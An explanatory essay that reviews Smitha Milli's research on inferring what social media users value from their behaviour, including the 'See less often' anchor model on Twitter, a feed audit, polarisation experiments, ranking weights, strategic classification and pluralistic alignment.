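The formula assumes that among people who don't value a notification, those who click are no more likely to press the button than those who don't click. But people often click to see what a tweet is about before deciding they want fewer like it. The network therefore needs an arrow from clicking to the button, so that the press rate can depend on both clicking and value.

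With that arrow, the model needs the rate at which clickers who don't value the notification press the button. The button data can't provide this rate unless we already know how many clickers don't value the notification, which is the original question. Milli and colleagues get the rate by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assume that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

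In the same example, suppose people click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. The click rate must then be 7% for notifications they don't value and 13% for those they do, so that the two average 10%. So 13 of every 20 clicks are on something the user values, which makes the probability of value given a click 0.65. The other 35% of clickers account for all the presses, so their press rate is about 14%. Retweeters have clicked too, so the model now compares their 0.5% press rate with 14% instead of 4%, and their probability of value rises to 0.965.

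### The Twitter study

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, covering all their interactions with algorithmic push notifications. They compared the full network with two simpler ones. Naive Bayes assumes that all behaviours are independent once value is known. The other network includes arrows for behaviours that require a click first, but none from clicking or opening to the "See less often" button. The numbers are the probability that a user values a notification, given one behaviour:

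| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | No arrows to the button | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite (like) | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

Milli and colleagues replaced negative results with 0, so the zero for clicks under naive Bayes was originally −1.194. Without the arrows to the button, most behaviours lowered the probability of value below its starting point of 0.5. In the full network, as they had expected, every behaviour raised it except opting out of notifications altogether.

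The full network also learned that the same behaviour can mean different things in different contexts. When a user stayed active in the app after opening a notification, the probability of value was 0.906 if they had opened it from their phone's home screen, but 0.641 if they had clicked on it from inside the app, presumably because they were using Twitter anyway. A weighted sum would give the activity the same weight in both cases.

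### What the anchor can't settle

For clicks and opens, the results depend more on the assumption about random and chosen notifications than on the anchor. The study doesn't give the click rates, but its equations produce 0.652 if people click on random notifications about 70% as often as on chosen ones. With the same click rates, assuming that users value 20% of random notifications instead of none would raise the figure to about 0.75.

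Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic and warn that it needs care. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, the notifications it chose would get more clicks whether or not users valued them. The model would then count those extra clicks as evidence that users value what they click, which is the mistake the method was meant to avoid.

The anchor has a different weakness with angry replies. The model assumes that among people who click on a tweet they don't value, those who reply are as likely to press "See less often" as those who don't. People who reply in anger and want to keep arguing may be much less likely to press it, and the model will then overestimate how much they value the tweet. The 0.932 score for replies could therefore reflect many arguments that people would rather have avoided. The same goes for lingering, which scores higher than a like even though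 people also linger on things that tempt them.

Pressing the button has an advantage over clicking as evidence about temptation, because it affects which notifications arrive later. In this way it resembles Ann's choice of a restaurant without cake. Milli's thesis makes a similar comparison with a social media user who blocks provocative accounts to avoid being tempted to look at them. But the button only helps with temptations that people notice and decide to do something about.

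Milli and colleagues checked the results only for plausibility, for example by confirming that a like was stronger evidence than a click. Plausible results are weak support, because they had added the arrows to the button after the earlier network gave implausible ones. They did have an independent reason to add the arrows, since people in the data were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening. They didn't report whether recommendations based on the new measure left anyone better off.

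### Five kinds of evidence

They also deliberately left out engagement results, arguing that if value differs from engagement, a rise in engagement can't show that a measure of value works. Instead, they propose using the five kinds of evidence in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook for test designers.

Evidence based on *content* is about whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value, which is doubtful if a platform records only clicks. Evidence based on *cognitive processes* is about why people behave as they do, and a platform could get it by interviewing users about why they like tweets. The plausibility checks are evidence based on *internal structure*, which is about whether the variables in the model relate to each other as expected.

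Evidence based on *relations with other variables* comes from outside the model. A platform could test whether its measure predicts what users say they value when asked, or whether it varies with the race or sex of a tweet's author when it shouldn't. Evidence based on *consequences* comes from using the measure. If more users complain or leave after a platform starts ranking by the measure, the designers should revise it.

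The Twitter study gathered evidence only on internal structure. Milli and colleagues reasonably say that validation has to be an ongoing process, but evidence from surveys and consequences matters most for the claim that the model measures value, because an internally consistent model could still be measuring something else, such as how annoying a notification is.

A Facebook test from 2022 gives some indirect support for using negative feedback. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the X in its corner, and added the predictions to its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and that the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. The support is indirect because Facebook didn't use dislikes to work out what replies or clicks mean.

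### People who change their settings

Platforms normally run randomised experiments to find out whether a new ranking has good consequences. Critics object that users rarely consent to these experiments. If users can turn a feature off, the platform could instead compare those who keep it with those who turn it off. Milli, Belli and Hardt tested this idea in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021), using four features for which Twitter had also run an experiment.

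Three of the features were forms of personalisation: algorithmic push notifications, algorithmic emails and the algorithmic timeline. The fourth was a filter that hides low-quality notifications. In each experiment, a random control group never got the feature, while the treatment group got it by default and could switch it off, which between 1% and 10% did. The average difference between the two groups, divided by the share of the treatment group who kept the feature, is the effect on those who kept it. For example, if the treatment group spends an average of 1.8 minutes more on Twitter than the control group and 90% keep the feature, the average effect on those people is 2 minutes.

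Milli and colleagues then ignored the control group and tried to recover the same effect by comparing people who kept the feature with people who switched it off. They used the raw difference and three standard statistical adjustments. Two of the adjustments included twelve traits, such as account age and the number of tweets and followers.

All four methods failed on all four features. For the three kinds of personalisation, they got the direction of the effect wrong. People who had switched personalisation off spent more time on Twitter, so the comparison suggested that personalisation reduces use, but the experiments showed that it increases use. For the quality filter, the methods got the direction right but overestimated, by a factor of 2.5 to 5, how much the filter reduced the blocking of strangers.

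One explanation is that people who change their settings are heavy users anyway. Another is that they are the minority who enjoy Twitter more without personalisation, in which case the off switch works as intended. Milli and colleagues can't tell which is true. They call this a Catch-22 because platforms give users control when nobody has an adequate model of what users want, but correcting for who uses the control requires such a model.

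This is also a reason to worry about the anchor method, which learns from people who choose to press a button. If heavy users both retweet more and press "See less often" more, the model will underestimate the value of a retweet. The network has no variable for user type. On the same platform, adjusting for a dozen traits didn't remove the differences between people who use controls and people who don't.

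Cunningham and colleagues add that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use the ranking controls, and some do so strategically, for example by reporting posts to hide them from others. Leaving a setting unchanged is also weak evidence of satisfaction. According to a 2021 Meta document they cite, only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

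### Did Twitter adopt it?

There is no public sign that Twitter, now X, ranks notifications by a hidden variable representing what users value. According to X's *Notifications Recommendations*, an undated help page, the main ranking model for regular users predicts how likely they are to open a notification and then like, repost, reply or quote. "See less often" counts as one of the user's preferences. The overview of X's published code describes the model the same way. The 2021 study shows that the method can run on Twitter's data, but it doesn't report using it to decide which notifications people received.

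There also seems to be no published follow-up testing the anchor method against surveys, and outsiders can't repeat the study without Twitter's data. Milli's thesis leaves open whether anchors could help learn an explicit model of how people choose, which would connect this work to reward-rational choice.

Platforms can more simply ask users what they value. If a random sample of users say whether a post was worth their time, a platform can learn how those answers relate to clicks and replies without assuming anything about a button or random notifications. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already surveyed users about individual posts, and Milli's later audit of Twitter's timeline also relied on asking users. *Long-Term User Value*, a 2025 policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends basing predictions of value on users'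 explicitly stated wishes and using surveys of regret as a check.

Few people answer surveys, and the wording affects the results. The answers are also hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' answers.

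## How did this research lead to the later work at Cornell Tech and Meta?

The anchor method is worth using only if what people engage with differs from what they value. Milli tested whether it does on Twitter's main feed as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Milli's stated goal there was to build algorithms that promote constructive conversation and bridge divides. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) published the results in a journal as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

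In a preprint of the audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) link it to Milli's earlier work by citing a method of Milli's that uses passive engagement only as far as it predicts stated preferences. This description fits the anchor method. They note that such methods assume algorithms exploit people's automatic biases, and they set out to test that assumption.

Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could mean that people follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed from the same accounts. People might also prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, so the researchers asked them whether they did.

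### The Twitter audit

They recruited 806 people in February 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a site for paid online tasks. Participants were adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

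Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

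| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm increases the time people spend on Twitter, but overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back.

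Readers may misjudge an author's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The study also captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show how the algorithm changes what people write.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed. For each participant, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's feed.

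The improvement was one-sided, though. Partisanship fell, almost entirely because the new feed had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

When tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues ranked the non-hostile ones above the hostile ones instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. Because there are only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so a platform could change a lot about a feed this way without overruling what users said.

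The test can't show how well this would work on a real platform. It drew on only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the feed offered any. The test also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them.

Platforms have already moved partly in this direction. The review by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop with 18 experts from seven platforms. As Milli and colleagues summarise it, the experts agreed that many platforms use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that this can improve user retention. They also agreed that posts' survey ratings usually correlate with platforms' measures of harmful content. According to the review, however, changes to ranking seldom shift broad attitudes, such as polarisation, enough for a typical experiment to detect.

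### Do feeds change people's politics?

The audit measured people's feelings immediately after they read a tweet, and those feelings may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for longer effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

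Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm changed some political opinions, making people more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current events. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the difference is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after switching it off.

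Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the chronological feed they used as a baseline in their audit already included accounts that the algorithm had led people to follow. If those accounts are angrier or more partisan than the ones people would have found for themselves, the audit underestimates the algorithm's total effect.

Experiments that target hostile posts directly have found changes in polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Moving flagged posts down the feed made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree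 scale, and adding more of them made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

Milli and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, from the off-switch work, are among the more than 40 co-authors of a much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election and assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on X, Facebook and Reddit. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and others added reliable news or posts that challenge political stereotypes.

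Taken together, the alternatives reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one could easily pass the usual significance threshold by chance. But chance is a less likely explanation here because all five alternatives pointed towards less polarisation and the effect is close in size to Piccardi's.

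Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. Users also reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. So a feed can make people less hostile without making them like it more, and Milli's audit also found a tension between these two goals. But the feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation with no significant drop in users' experience. Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar result from a two-month experiment, in which a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

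The audit's claim about stated preferences has held up better than any claim about lasting polarisation. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about basic values such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

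Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and X gives replies a lot of weight. The engagement data came from only 149 people, and the study didn't test the cause directly. Still, the study supports the worry that the 2021 anchor model overestimated the value of replies.

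### How much should each signal count?

Somebody still has to decide how much weight a ranking gives to each signal. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out the best weights in a simple model with one user and two producers, one of whom makes the more valuable item. The platform's prediction for behaviour $j$ on an item is

$$y_j = v + b_j + \xi_j + e_j$$

where $v$ is the item's true value to the user, $b_j$ is the user's bias towards that behaviour on that item, $\xi_j$ is random prediction error and $e_j$ is the producer's effort to attract the behaviour, for example with a clickbait title. A behaviour's *value-faithfulness*, $VF_j$, is how much more of it the better item gets on average when neither producer manipulates anything. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the prediction error, the weights that most often put the better item first are

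$$w_j \propto \frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4, while both are 1 for clicks. Clicks should then get twice the weight of likes, even though likes are more value-faithful. With these weights, the better item comes first 84% of the time, compared with 80% when weighting by value-faithfulness alone and 76% when using only likes.

Manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for the user. It is equally hard for both producers, and both gain the same from ranking first, so they put in the same effort and neither gets ahead. The wasted effort leaves both worse off, so they do better when the platform gives more weight to behaviours that are hard to fake.

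This result depends on its assumptions. If a clickbait farm could attract clicks with less effort than a newspaper, their efforts wouldn't cancel out and users would suffer. Milli and colleagues also note that the result fails if producers' effort improves their content.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. At the time, Facebook gave "love", "haha", "wow", "sorry" and "angry" reactions five times the weight of a like. The researchers assumed that a "love" means the user valued the link, and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They describe this as a simplified version of the anchor method. Their weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's weights, and the top links included less misinformation and came from better sources.

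The misinformation finding is more convincing than the one about value, because fact-checkers supplied the misinformation measure independently. The value score relies on the same assumption about "love" that determined the weights. A "love" may be as ambiguous as the likes that Milli rejected as an anchor in 2021. The test also left out manipulation by producers.

### People who adapt to the rules

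The idea that producers adapt to the ranking resembles Milli's Berkeley work with Hardt on *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. This link is an interpretation, because *Choosing the Right Weights* cites Hardt's earlier work on the subject but not Milli's own.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) consider an institution, such as a bank, that accepts people who seem likely enough to succeed. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising their apparent chance of repaying by 10 percentage points costs them 0.5. Anyone up to 20 points below the cutoff will then raise their apparent chance enough to reach it. If the bank wants borrowers with at least a 50% chance of repaying and sets the cutoff at 50%, it will also accept applicants whose actual chance is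 between 30% and 50%.

The bank can fix this by raising the cutoff to 70%. Then only people who really have at least a 50% chance will get the loan. But an applicant with a 60% chance, who used to get the loan without spending anything, now has to spend 0.5 on looking better. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to people who deserve acceptance the *social burden*. They prove that, under broad conditions on costs, an institution can't improve on the accuracy of the ordinary cutoff without increasing this burden. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

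One of their examples is a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict quality, but it is easy to inflate, so a ranking designed to account for manipulation should give it little weight. *Choosing the Right Weights* later gives similar advice for benefiting producers.

Applicants may also respond by becoming more reliable. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove that designing a rule to encourage real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, because the designer has to know which changes cause better outcomes and which only look good. A platform that wanted its weights to encourage better journalism would face the same problem.

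### From one person to many

According to a Yale speaker biography, Milli works in Meta's AI & Society group on *pluralistic alignment*, which means making machine learning systems work for people with differing viewpoints.

The earlier reward-learning models assume one person with one reward function. A system that applies them to many people's pooled choices can count disagreement as error. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$ gives A a reward higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ and treats the other 40% of choices as mistakes. A system that maximises this reward gives A to everyone, including the people who prefer B.

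Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which Milli lists as a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models.

This affects how developers collect feedback. They usually generate several answers to a question and ask people to pick one. If the answers all reflect similar values, someone with different values can't express them, and asking more people won't help. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the choice set is too narrow.

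Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, which makes each answer in a set less likely to resemble the others. Prompting a model to write deliberately different answers was enough to help alignment methods learn preferences that vary between people. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the same five countries. The dataset records what different people want, but developers still have to decide what a model should do when people disagree.

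*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), by Revel, Milli and colleagues, applies a rule from voting theory called *justified representation* to comment sections. If 100 readers see five comments, any 20 readers who all approve of the same comment must include at least one who approves of one of the five. Adding the rule brought in more viewpoints and was compatible with ranking for engagement or civility. The guarantee is weak, since the other 19 readers may see nothing they approve of.

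*CTRL-Rec* (2025), by Carroll, Milli and colleagues, lets users tell a recommender what they want in ordinary language. It predicts how well each item matches the request and adds that prediction to the usual weighted sum. In a study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls.

Feedback can also contain preferences that developers wouldn't want their models to learn. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues introduced a tool for finding such preferences. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

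Meta's commercial interest in how people judge ranking algorithms is a reason to want independent tests of Milli's recent work on ranking. The Twitter audit and *Choosing the Right Weights* both list Cornell Tech as Milli's affiliation, and the second criticizes Facebook's weights. There is no public evidence that Facebook or Instagram uses representative ranking, CTRL-Rec or the weights formula. Platforms use surveys in their rankings, but nothing shows that they started because of Milli's research.
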